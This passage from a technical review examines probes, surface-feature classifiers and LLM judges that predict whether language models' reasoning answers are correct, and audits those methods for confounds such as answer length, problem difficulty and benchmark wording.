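| Mistral, cn-k12 | 65.5% | 67.1% | 68.5% | 71.4% |

The probe beats BERT in every row, even before the model has written anything. At that point there is no reasoning to judge, so both classifiers are probably estimating how hard the question is for the model. For Llama on Olympiad problems, the full trace does not improve that estimate. The full trace helps most on AQuA, where it raises the probe's score by 9 points for Llama and 15 for Mistral.

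Afzal and colleagues think the gap between the classifiers arises because BERT relies on shallow cues, such as the structure of the question, and cannot track a calculation as it grows, while the hidden states contain information about the intermediate results. BERT's falling accuracy on Llama's traces fits this explanation.

The gap does not show that the text lacks the information, because a language model computes its hidden states from the text, and anyone with the model can recreate them from a finished trace. BERT also accepts only 512 tokens, and an Olympiad question plus Llama's trace averages about 470, so some exceed the limit. A newer encoder might close part of the gap. The probe may also have a slight advantage because the researchers compared its accuracy across layers on the test set.

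BERT outperforms the probe at several points partway through Mistral's AQuA traces, including every point from 60% to 90%. The researchers found a likely reason, which is that Mistral often writes that the question must contain a mistake when its result matches none of the options. In one example, it calculates 25/189 and says the listed options are wrong. Such a remark is a surface cue, but also good evidence that the answer is incorrect.

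### Probing each intermediate answer

The traces in that study had at most 512 tokens. Reasoning models write much more, and they often reach an answer, doubt it and try another route. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to judge each of these intermediate answers. They used five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, together with QwQ-32B, and prepared the traces as follows:

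1. They split each trace into paragraphs at blank lines.
2. They started a new chunk at each paragraph containing a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check".
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer in each chunk, if there was one, and compared it with the true answer.
4. They merged any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one.
5. They recorded the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each chunk.

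The probe predicts from this one hidden state whether the chunk's answer is correct. Many of the best probes were logistic regressions, so a linear classifier can often detect correctness from the hidden state.

The next table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school word problems (GSM8K), two levels of competition mathematics (MATH and AIME) and logic puzzles (KnowLogic). The third column shows the accuracy of always choosing the more common label, estimated from the precision and recall reported in the paper.

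| Dataset | Probe accuracy | Most common label | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | about 71% | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| MATH | 80% | about 70% | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| AIME | 85% | about 88% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| KnowLogic | 62% | about 55% | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The probe's highest accuracy, on AIME, is the least impressive because only about 12% of the test answers were correct, so labeling every answer wrong would be more accurate. The AUROC of 0.80 shows that the probe still ranks answers usefully, but the ranking covers answers to different problems, so difficulty probably contributes to it. The AIME test is also small, and one of the larger models reached an AUROC above 0.9 on only 104 answers to 25 problems.

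Calibration measures how closely the probe's probabilities match the share of answers that are correct. If it gives 100 answers a probability of 0.8 and 75 are correct, the gap is 0.05. The calibration error averages such gaps over the range of probabilities. Zhang and colleagues describe the error as below 0.1, and it usually is, but it reaches 0.13 or 0.14 in three of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

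The probes' rankings transfer between datasets better than their probabilities do. With the same Llama model, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.83 on GSM8K and 0.76 on AIME, and a probe trained on logic puzzles reached 0.81 on AIME. But all three transferred probes had calibration errors of 0.25 to 0.31 on AIME, so a threshold chosen on one dataset could work badly on another. Transfer from mathematics to logic was weak, with an AUROC of 0.56 for the probe trained on GSM8K and 0.63 for the one trained on MATH.

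Some of the signal appears before the model states its answer. On MATH, a probe was 65% accurate after the first tenth of a chunk, 69% halfway through, 74% near the end and 79% at its best. About 70% of the MATH answers were correct, so the early figures may be no better than always predicting "correct". Most of the useful information seems to appear close to the answer.

Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the Llama model early on MATH. The system accepted the first intermediate answer whose estimated probability of being correct exceeded a threshold:

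| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model finish | 88.6% | none |
| Stop above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The loss at the lower threshold is about two problems out of 500. A simpler rule that stopped after a fixed number of answers was about 82.5% accurate at a similar number of tokens, compared with 87.4% for the probe with a threshold of 0.80.

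The point at which a trace is stopped matters as much as the score. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama halfway through its traces and asked for an immediate answer. That answer matched the eventual one on only 40 of 100 AQuA problems and 28 of 100 Olympiad problems, presumably because many of the calculations were unfinished. Zhang and colleagues stopped traces only where the model had already reached an answer.

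### Reading positions instead of pooling the trace

Probing at intermediate answers avoids much of the dilution that pooling causes. In the MATH training data, the Llama model produced about six chunks per problem, averaging about 600 tokens each. Mean pooling would combine roughly 3,700 token vectors into one vector with a single label. If the first three answers were wrong and the last three right, that vector would mix evidence from both. The probe instead uses six hidden states, each with its own label and each taken where the model has just completed an answer.

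The hidden state at the end of a chunk still has to summarise everything before it, but the model also uses it to choose what to write next, which is often either "wait" or a final conclusion. The probe may partly detect which is coming, and a model about to conclude is probably more likely to be right.

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a method between the two approaches. Its classifier scores the hidden states of the last 16 tokens in five layers, then averages the 80 scores. Mean pooling averages the vectors before scoring them. The order matters here because the classifier uses decision trees; with a linear classifier, both orders would give the same result. Using only the last 16 tokens also leaves out hundreds of earlier ones that could dilute the signal.

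On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.86 on GSM8K and 0.88 on MATH. The total log-probability of the final tokens gave 0.78 and 0.67, and asking the model for its own confidence gave 0.68 and 0.79. The better of two fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter verifiers scored slightly higher, at 0.88 and 0.90, but it was trained on more than 250,000 examples, compared with about 5,000 for the probe.

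Hidden states near the end of the answer were the most informative, though even those from the first few tokens predicted better than chance. The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also had a large effect. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.74 when the researchers trained and tested at temperature 0, and 0.91 when they did both at 1.1. They suggest that mistakes at high temperatures are easier to detect. An AUROC measured at one sampling setting may therefore be a poor guide to performance at another.

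The scores were less useful for choosing among many answers to one question. As the number of samples increased to 16, keeping the highest-scoring answer eventually did worse than taking the most common one. The researchers suspect false positives, since a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong answer that the probe rates highly. Weighting each answer's vote by its score worked best.

### Agreement with a judge's ratings

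The labels discussed so far come from comparing an answer with a reference. Li and colleagues' probes, described earlier, instead predict DeepSeek-V3's ratings from a small model's hidden states. Their system, INSPECTOR, pools these states, typically by averaging them, and reduces the result to 50 numbers before classification.

The table shows how well probes on Qwen3-1.7B predicted whether DeepSeek-V3 would give a rating of at least 4 out of 5. The scores are F1 averaged over both classes, weighted by class size. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

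| Rated aspect | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | 76% | 79% | 68% |
| Logicality | 73% | 84% | 74% |
| Informativeness | 72% | 85% | 81% |
| Fluency | 88% | 93% | 96% |
| Factuality | 81% | 73% | 87% |

Asking the same model to write a rating gave 35–70%. This supports Li and colleagues' main claim that a small model's hidden states can contain more information about quality than its written ratings. But fluency, the aspect closest to style, was the easiest to predict on all three datasets. Averaging suits fluency because clumsy wording usually affects many tokens, while a fatal logical error may affect only a few.

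The test sets were very small because Li and colleagues kept equal numbers of answers at each rating, and some ratings were rare. For fluency on GSM8K, this left 85 answers, 17 of them for testing, so each test answer changes accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

The comparison with a text-only model is also weak. RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, scored 44–47% on the two-class task. If 10 of the 17 fluency answers have low ratings, a classifier that labels every answer low quality gets exactly RoBERTa's score, 43.57%. RoBERTa had apparently learned nothing from the few training examples, so its score does not show how much a better text classifier could detect.

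Transfer between datasets was also poor. When Li and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, or the reverse, scores ranged from 24% to 63%. Half of the ten results were below 45%, which is about what a classifier would score by labeling every response low quality. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the two-class probes as robust to a change of dataset.

Even perfect agreement with DeepSeek-V3 would not show that a probe's verdicts are correct. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of answers and a probe agrees with the judge on 80%. The probe could be right about 70% to 90% of the answers, depending on how many of its disagreements fall on the judge's mistakes. If the disagreements were unrelated to the mistakes, the probe would be right about 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the answers.

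A judge is more reliable when it has a reference answer. When Afzal and colleagues had people re-label their Llama test sets, the annotators agreed with GPT-4o mini's reference-based labels on 91–95% of answers. DeepSeek-V3 rated answers without a reference, although its ratings could have been checked against the answer keys for GSM8K and MATH.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the ratings are useful. Li and colleagues trained a student model on the answers their probes ranked highest. It did about as well as one trained on DeepSeek-V3's own selection, and both generally did better than one trained on randomly chosen answers. The ratings therefore identify better training material, but the improvement could come from clear explanations as well as correct results.

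### Surface features in mathematics, science and code

In *Code Correctness Is Not in the Text*, Chi (2026) tested how well a classifier performs without embeddings or hidden states. The data are 31,040 traces from one 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, covering mathematics competitions, GPQA science questions and LiveCodeBench programming tasks.

Some features summarise the probabilities of the tokens. Others measure how the vocabulary changes over the trace. Chi divides the text into windows of 40 words and compares two windows A and B by their overlap,

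J(A, B) = words in both A and B / words in either A or B

One feature averages this overlap across neighbouring windows to measure continuity. Another counts the pairs of windows at least two places apart whose overlap exceeds 0.30, to measure how often the model returns to earlier ideas. After a step that reduces the number of features, a separate logistic regression for each subject combines them.

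| Subject | Traces | Final AUROC | Average AUROC over the trace | 95% interval for the average | Gain from best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7,680 | 0.982 | 0.968 | 0.931–0.980 | 10.0 points |
| Science | 12,672 | 0.841 | 0.827 | 0.775–0.822 | 8.0 points |
| Coding | 10,688 | 0.407 | 0.432 | 0.404–0.464 | −0.6 points |

The average covers ten points, from 10% to 100% of the trace. The science average lies outside its own confidence interval, so at least one of those figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation. The repository accompanying *Cross-Domain Limits of Hand-Crafted CoT-Surface Features* (2026) lists an AUROC of 0.434 for coding, but the main write-up gives 0.434 as an average over four points and 0.407 as the final value.

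Chi concludes that the features measure reasoning quality in mathematics, where the count of returns to earlier ideas contributes most. Trace length could also explain the result. A trace with n windows has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 pairs at least two places apart that could count as returns, so doubling the length from 100 to 200 windows roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 4,851 to 19,701. Hard problems tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers, so the count could predict correctness without detecting confusion in the reasoning.

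Length could also explain why the mathematics AUROC reaches 95% of its final value after a tenth of the trace. The first tenth of a 20,000-word trace is 2,000 words, compared with 500 for a 5,000-word trace, so the size of the excerpt reveals the length of the complete trace. A system would not know that length while the model was still writing.

Most of the 0.982 must come from comparisons between traces for different problems. The number of traces corresponds to 64 attempts at each of 120 mathematics problems, so if all of them were in one test set, at most one in 120 pairs of a correct and an incorrect trace would come from the same problem. The 10-point gain from choosing among 64 attempts is better evidence that the features separate right from wrong answers to a single question.

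In science, average token confidence alone scores 0.809 and the full set of features barely improves on it, so the signal comes mainly from the model's probabilities. *CoRA* (2026) found a similar pattern using only features of the wording. These features predicted correctness best in mathematics, while many AUROCs on medical and elementary science questions were only 0.50–0.60.

### Why an AUROC can fall below chance

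An AUROC of 0.407 for coding means that failing attempts usually score higher than passing ones. If this reversal were stable, flipping the scores would give a useful AUROC of 0.593. But Chi's other tests with coding features mostly gave AUROCs near 0.5. A neural network scored 0.499–0.507, a separate classifier with 19 features scored 0.481, and the best of 83 features designed for code reached 0.565. Together, these results suggest a lack of reliable signal more than a consistent reversal.

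Testing on new problems can push an AUROC below 0.5 even when the features contain no information. Suppose a researcher divides the problems into two equal groups, one with 60% correct attempts and the other with 40%, and trains on each group to score the other. With no useful features, the classifier gives every attempt the share of correct answers in its training group. The easier problems all score 0.4 and the harder ones 0.6. If the researcher combines the two sets of scores, the AUROC is

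0.4 × 0.4 + ½ × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.40

The first term covers pairs in which the correct attempt scores higher, and the second covers ties. Chi kept training and test problems separate, so this kind of effect could have contributed. A feature may also have had opposite relationships with correctness in the training and test problems.

Chi also removed circular passages from the traces, such as those where the model repeatedly reconsiders a condition. The coding AUROC barely changed, from 0.460 to 0.466. The mathematics AUROC fell from 0.502 to 0.453, which Chi interprets as evidence that the circular passages were informative. But the classifier was already at chance on this mathematics subset, so there was no measurable signal to lose.

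A comparison based on self-consistency, the agreement among several attempts, reached 0.961 for coding. Chi takes this to mean that correctness can be predicted from other information. But the calculation uses the true answers to identify the majority answer, so a working system would need those answers to achieve the same result.

Other evidence suggests that coding traces do contain surface signals. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) analysed 966 traces for problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Correct traces averaged about 351 steps and incorrect ones about 607, and certain kinds of step came significantly later in the incorrect traces. In Jaulmes and Alam's experiment, classifying programming traces by length alone was 81.6% accurate. These signals may mostly reflect difficulty, but they make it unlikely that surface features always fail on code.

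Chi's conclusion is narrower than the paper's title. It covers only these hand-made features on one model and leaves open whether probes, LLM judges or classifiers trained on the raw text would do better. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) provides some support for probes. A code model's hidden states separated passing from failing programs with an AUROC of 0.67–0.69 when the edits to the programs were as small as replacing `<` with `<=`.

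### Judges that read the reasoning

An LLM judge can process every step of a trace, but the steps can lead it to accept a wrong answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges evaluate the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. The judges had to reply without reasoning first.

The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The shares are calculated from the paper's figures. Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4%.

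| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answer only | With its reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answer only | With its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B's reasoning made the weak judge much more likely to accept that model's wrong answers, while two of the three stronger judges became better at rejecting them. The share of correct answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected also rose, from about 9% to 44%. DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge. Tu and colleagues suggest that its incorrect explanations are plausible and well organised enough to convince even strong models.

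Easy datasets can hide this problem. On GSM8K, where 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct, adding the reasoning raised the weak judge's agreement with the answer key from 75.2% to 94.6%, because the judge accepted 99% of the answers. On a balanced set of 140 MATH answers, adding the reasoning lowered the same judge's agreement from 67.9% to 57.9% and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%.

To test the effect of fluency, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit, and left the answers unchanged. When the statements came at the beginning, the share of answers accepted fell from 91.0% to 61.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 48.6% to 18.4% for GPT-4o. When they came at the end, it fell to 86.0% for Qwen3-8B and 39.2% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted almost nothing in either case.

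These judges evidently respond to how coherent the reasoning is, even when the disruption does not affect the answer. The instructions may exaggerate the effect. A judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a judge that only became less confident counted as rejecting the answer. The judges are also all older models, and newer ones that reason before giving a verdict may be harder to mislead.

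### Task, representation and label

Across the studies, hidden states near a completed answer help predict whether it is correct, at least in mathematics. Correctness can also be predicted to some extent from very little of the trace, which suggests that the predictions partly reflect question difficulty. Differences in study design could explain much of the remaining disagreement.

One difference is the task. A mathematics trace often states its result several times, so a reader can see whether the model keeps reaching the same answer. A coding trace may describe a sensible plan without working out what the finished program does on an unusual input. Chi's features also come from the reasoning before the program, while the code probes discussed earlier process the finished program.

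The choice of representation matters even for the same model and text. Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model, without training on long reasoning, gave a much weaker signal on MATH than its reasoning counterpart. Piotrowski and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.88 on MATH with a Llama 3.1 8B model that also lacked this training. They combined 80 hidden states per answer instead of using one, and trained on answers sampled at five temperatures. The weak signal that Zhang and colleagues found may therefore be due as much to the probe and its training data as to the model.

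The meaning of a high score depends on how the training data was labeled. Zhang and colleagues label each intermediate answer, while Chi labels only the final result of each attempt. A trace with a mistake that is later corrected therefore has both positive and negative labels in Zhang and colleagues' dataset, but a single positive label in Chi's. Li and colleagues' labels depend on DeepSeek-V3's judgments, so a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can get a favorable label if DeepSeek-V3 rates it well.

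Scoring several representations on the same traces and checked labels would distinguish between these explanations. Chi's collection suits this well because it has 64 attempts per problem. Calculating the AUROC separately for each problem would control for difficulty, and matching attempts by length would show whether the trajectory features detect anything besides length.

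## Tests that remove surface cues or change the data

An audit checks how well a classifier that seems to predict correctness still works without a particular cue or on different data. Each test rules out one mistaken explanation for a high score, so a classifier can pass several tests and fail the next.

### Baselines that use only a surface cue

The simplest audit is to train a second classifier on answer length alone. *HalluCXR* (2026) did this for models that interpret chest X-rays. A logistic regression on four features, including length and the model's confidence, predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.858. Length alone reached 0.843, so the other three features added only 0.015.

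If a baseline that uses only length or word counts scores well above chance, a classifier's similar score need not come from detecting correctness. The classifier doesn't necessarily use length or word counts either, because two methods can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. A classifier that beats the baseline may be using another surface cue. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that their word-overlap baseline, which scored 0.98 on HaluEval, was near chance on another dataset, HaluBench, where the best trained probes reached 0.91. Word overlap therefore doesn't explain the probes' success on HaluBench, but length or differences between the dataset's subject areas might.

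Adding new features to a baseline and measuring the gain is more informative. Bulut took the question-only baseline described earlier, which had an AUROC of 0.83, and added 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of the model's reasoning. The AUROC rose to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167. The test was too small to show whether the early reasoning adds nothing or a lot.

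### Removing length from a code probe

Regression can remove a cue from the vector itself. For each dimension h_j of a hidden state and a text of n tokens, a researcher fits

h_j = a_j + b_j·n + r_j

and gives the classifier only the remainder, r_j. If the fitted line predicts 4.0 for a 300-token text and the actual value is 4.6, the classifier receives 0.6.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested a probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests. Qwen3-4B-Instruct attempted 444 LiveCodeBench tasks and solved 40.1% on the first attempt. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Di Cicco averaged the results over 50 random splits and chose the layer using only the training tasks.

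| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with prompt length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length only | 0.657 |

Prompt length alone predicts better than chance, perhaps because harder tasks need longer descriptions, but regressing it out lowers the probe's score by only 0.039, so the probe measures more than length. The regression removes only linear relationships, so the hidden state could still encode whether a prompt is unusually short or long. But Di Cicco also trained three kinds of nonlinear model on prompt length, and none scored above 0.657.

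Other properties of the task could still explain the remaining signal, such as its topic, its difficulty or the length of program it requires. Program length could matter because Di Cicco limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens, so any attempt at a task that needed a longer program would fail. If harder tasks have longer descriptions, regressing out description length also removes some information about the chance of success.

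### A forecast is not a judgement

This probe estimates how likely the model is to solve the task. It cannot assess whether a particular answer is correct, because it uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which depends only on the prompt. If the model then samples two programs, one that passes and one that fails, both get the same score. A model that always picks the most probable token will write the same program every time, so the estimate could in principle be perfect for that program, but the probe would still give the same score to any other program submitted for the task.

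*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares probes applied before and after the models wrote the code. The models wrote ten programs per problem.

| Model and position of the hidden state | AUROC, all programs | AUROC, same-problem pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, end of prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, end of code | 0.895 | 0.620 |
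| gpt-oss-20b, end of prompt | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss-20b, end of code | 0.864 | 0.781 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the finished program adds almost nothing to the overall AUROC. The same-problem figures at the end of the prompt should be exactly 0.5 because all programs for a problem share a prompt, but tiny numerical differences between runs may have broken the ties. For gpt-oss, the probe at the end of the code separates good programs from bad ones much better, so hidden states can contain information about a particular answer.

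### Same-prompt pairs and problem-level splits

Comparing answers to the same prompt holds the question, topic and difficulty constant. This tests whether a classifier can separate right answers from wrong ones on the same question, which a high overall AUROC does not show. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a score based only on each task's difficulty had an overall AUROC of 0.945 for predicting whether an AI agent's run would fail, but exactly 0.5 within tasks. A predictor that used the first five turns of the run reached 0.543 within tasks. Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts success from the first four tokens of a reasoning trace. The reconstruction had an AUROC of 0.849 overall and 0.496 within problems.

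Winning these comparisons doesn't prove that a classifier detects correctness. A probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) scored the correct answer higher in 74% of same-question pairs. In a second set of 237 pairs, the correct response usually took longer to state its final answer. The probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where the incorrect response stated its answer first, but in only 52% of the others. It may therefore have detected when a response states its final answer. Matching pairs for style would not necessarily remove this cue, because responses with similar styles can still state their answers at different points.

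How a researcher splits the data also matters. If each problem has ten answers and a random 80% of all answers go into the training set, each test answer will have about seven answers to the same problem in the training set. A classifier can then score well by recognising the problem and predicting its usual outcome, which doesn't help on new problems. Keeping all answers to a problem on the same side of the split prevents this, but it doesn't remove cues that run through the whole dataset.

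### When wording gives away the label

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such cues in benchmarks for identifying which step caused an AI agent's run to fail. One of these benchmarks, Who&When Pro, creates failures by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to induce an error, then letting the run continue. That step is then labeled as the correct answer.

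The classifier was a logistic regression on words and word pairs. It scored each step in isolation, without the task or the rest of the run, and chose the step with the highest score. Using only the agent's written reasoning, it found the annotated error in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from a system called smolagents. Always choosing the last step would have been right in 52.1% of them. When the error was at an earlier step, the classifier found it 90.8% of the time. In a second system, ALFAgent, it found all 311 errors, while GPT-4.1, with access to the whole run, found 58.8%. Training and test runs came from different tasks, so the classifier had not memorised the tasks.

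In one run, the agent writes that it has accounted for a book and should now put it in place. This is a mistake only because the agent has not found the book, as the earlier steps show, but the classifier still flags the step. Words such as "already", "now" and "keeps" had some of the largest weights. The process that created the errors may have left its own patterns of wording, as in HaluEval's false answers, and an embedding of the step could preserve them.

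Removing the most obvious cues would not have solved the problem. Deleting stock phrases such as "repetitive loop" lowered accuracy on ALFAgent only to 98.4%, and at most 28.9% of the errors could be identified from reasoning length.

This audit shows that a judge can score high without checking a step against the rest of the run. It does not show that every successful judge uses the cue, so Xu and Gao tested that separately. In ALFAgent, the written reasoning stops after the induced error, so the last step with any reasoning is the right choice in 310 of 311 runs. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, GPT-4.1's score fell by 4.2 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.0. Smaller models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, which had scored at least 99.7%, fell by 31 to 99 points.

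Some wording may also be legitimate evidence of a mistake. For example, one agent argues that a CD can replace a mobile phone, which a careful reader could recognise as wrong without seeing the other steps. The tests do not distinguish this kind of evidence from wording that reflects how the benchmark was made.

Another check is to compare how well a probe locates induced and naturally occurring errors. On the AFTraj benchmark, a linear probe on Qwen3-8B's hidden states located 77.8% of induced errors but only 30.9% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the induced errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Part of the probe's drop may be due to subject matter, because all the coding failures in the test were induced.

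### Code signals in a new language or benchmark

Testing on new data rules out reliance on cues found only in the training set. Campos and colleagues changed either the programming language or the benchmark. They used LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks, and tested 454 of the LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss each judged their own programs by answering "Yes" or "No" to whether the code was correct. The researchers compared five scores, all but the correctness direction taken from this step:

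- Confidence is the probability of "Yes".
- The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state.
- The correctness direction is the PCA method from the earlier experiments on code, with the separate prompt used there.
- The value probe is a logistic regression on six numbers that control the model's verdict. To find them, the researchers copied part of one program's hidden state into another's and learned which part made the verdict follow.
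- Counterfactual simulation copies a program's six numbers into the model's judgements of 16 other programs and measures how far those verdicts move towards "Yes".

The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether a program passes its tests when the language stays the same and when it changes.

| Signal | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
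|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Correctness direction | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.710 |
| Value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

Confidence hardly changes, which makes it a strong baseline for a new language. For Qwen3-Coder, the last three methods stay 0.044 to 0.055 ahead of it, while the probe's remaining lead is not statistically significant. For gpt-oss, no trained method is significantly better than confidence after the change. A sixth method, EigenScore, measures agreement among several programs for one problem. On LiveCodeBench, it predicted which problems Qwen3-Coder usually solves no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.504.

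Changing the benchmark seems to lower scores less. Methods trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.58–0.66 on BigCodeBench, compared with 0.59–0.69 for those trained on BigCodeBench itself. But the methods may transfer because both datasets share a cue. In the language test, every method scored only 0.58–0.64 on pairs of programs for the same problem, so much of what transfers is the ability to recognise problems that the model tends to fail.

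Campos and colleagues also predicted whether the model's own verdict was right. For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe did best in a new language, with an AUROC of 0.728 compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe and 0.643 for confidence. But when trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, all three trained methods fell slightly below chance for Qwen3-Coder.

### Correctness probes on other tasks

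Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes on seven question datasets. Probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but poorly to or from biology and arithmetic. For most pairs of datasets, the probes' weight vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5. More similar probes tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

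A probe can pass every earlier test and still fail on other datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, which pairs correct and incorrect answers to the same question. They kept all answers to a question on the same side of the train-test split, and answer length alone had an AUROC of only 0.54. The next table shows how the probes performed on three other datasets, which cover science, common sense and fact-checking. For the last column, they trained on several datasets but not the one being tested.

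| Model | TruthfulQA | Other datasets, trained on TruthfulQA | Other datasets, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |

A probe that fails to transfer is not a general detector of correctness, but the model's hidden states may still contain a general signal that a different probe could find. Joint training helped here, but Azizian and colleagues still found large losses when they trained on every task except the target. Their tasks were more varied, and they scored answers that the model wrote, while Cho and colleagues used answers supplied by the datasets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on all its domains at once did well on each, although one single-domain probe scored only 0.28 on another set. That result supports a shared signal, but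 it doesn't show how the probe would perform on an unfamiliar domain.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to improve transfer by changing the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a small neural network to predict whether that word was accurate. Every answer appeared equally often with an accurate and an inaccurate word, so no feature of the answer could predict the label by itself. They trained on TriviaQA and tested on two other datasets with three models. Ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA for two of the models, but the new probes did better in five of the six tests on the other datasets. For Gemma-2-2b on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.653, compared with 0.541 for the ordinary one.

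The new labels do not fully remove surface cues. If short answers are correct 80% of the time and long ones 20%, a network can predict "accurate" when "True" follows a short answer or "False" follows a long one, and be right 80% of the time using only length and the added word. The ordinary probes also used a different token position, so the labels may not be the only reason for the improvement.

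### Answer format in model routing

Choosing which language model should answer a prompt raises a similar problem. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) embedded prompts from two benchmark collections, RouterBench and SPROUT. For each new prompt, their simplest router finds the 100 most similar training prompts and selects the model that did best on them, after a penalty for cost.

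With the GTE encoder, more than 95% of these neighbours came from the same benchmark as the new prompt. When the researchers left that benchmark out of the training data, most neighbours came from a single other benchmark, often one that was a poor guide for choosing a model. The router then did no better than always choosing the best single model.

Hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worked better than GTE. They also nearly always matched a prompt to others with the same answer format (multiple choice or free text). To test whether format explained the improvement, Torti and colleagues restricted GTE to retrieving prompts with the same format. The scores are average accuracy minus the cost penalty.

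| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| GTE | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| GTE, same answer format only | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| Hidden states | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

The restriction recovers about 92% of the gain on RouterBench and 27% on SPROUT. It also changes which benchmarks supply the neighbours, so even the 92% may not be due to format alone. Much of the RouterBench gain came from better estimates of cost rather than correctness.

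These embeddings represent prompts, so the study doesn't directly test whether response embeddings capture errors. Classifiers built on response embeddings also need testing on benchmarks missing from their training data, because responses within a benchmark share topics and formats too. Azizian and colleagues found a similar pattern in hidden states at the end of answers, which clustered mainly by task and secondarily by correctness. The advantage of hidden states over GTE may not hold for responses.

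### A worked audit

Suppose a developer tests an embedding classifier on 100 programming problems that were not in its training data, with ten answers to each. Eight of the ten answers pass on half of the problems, and two of the ten pass on the other half. The AUROC is 0.80 over all answers and 0.55 on pairs of answers to the same problem.

There are 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, which make 250,000 pairs. Each problem contributes 8 × 2 = 16 same-prompt pairs, or 1,600 in total, which is only 0.64% of all pairs. If B is the AUROC on pairs from different prompts, then

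0.80 = 0.0064 × 0.55 + 0.9936 × B

so B is about 0.802. Even a perfect ranking within every problem would raise the overall figure only to about 0.803. As in the earlier example of easy and hard questions, knowing only which problems are easy would also give 0.80.

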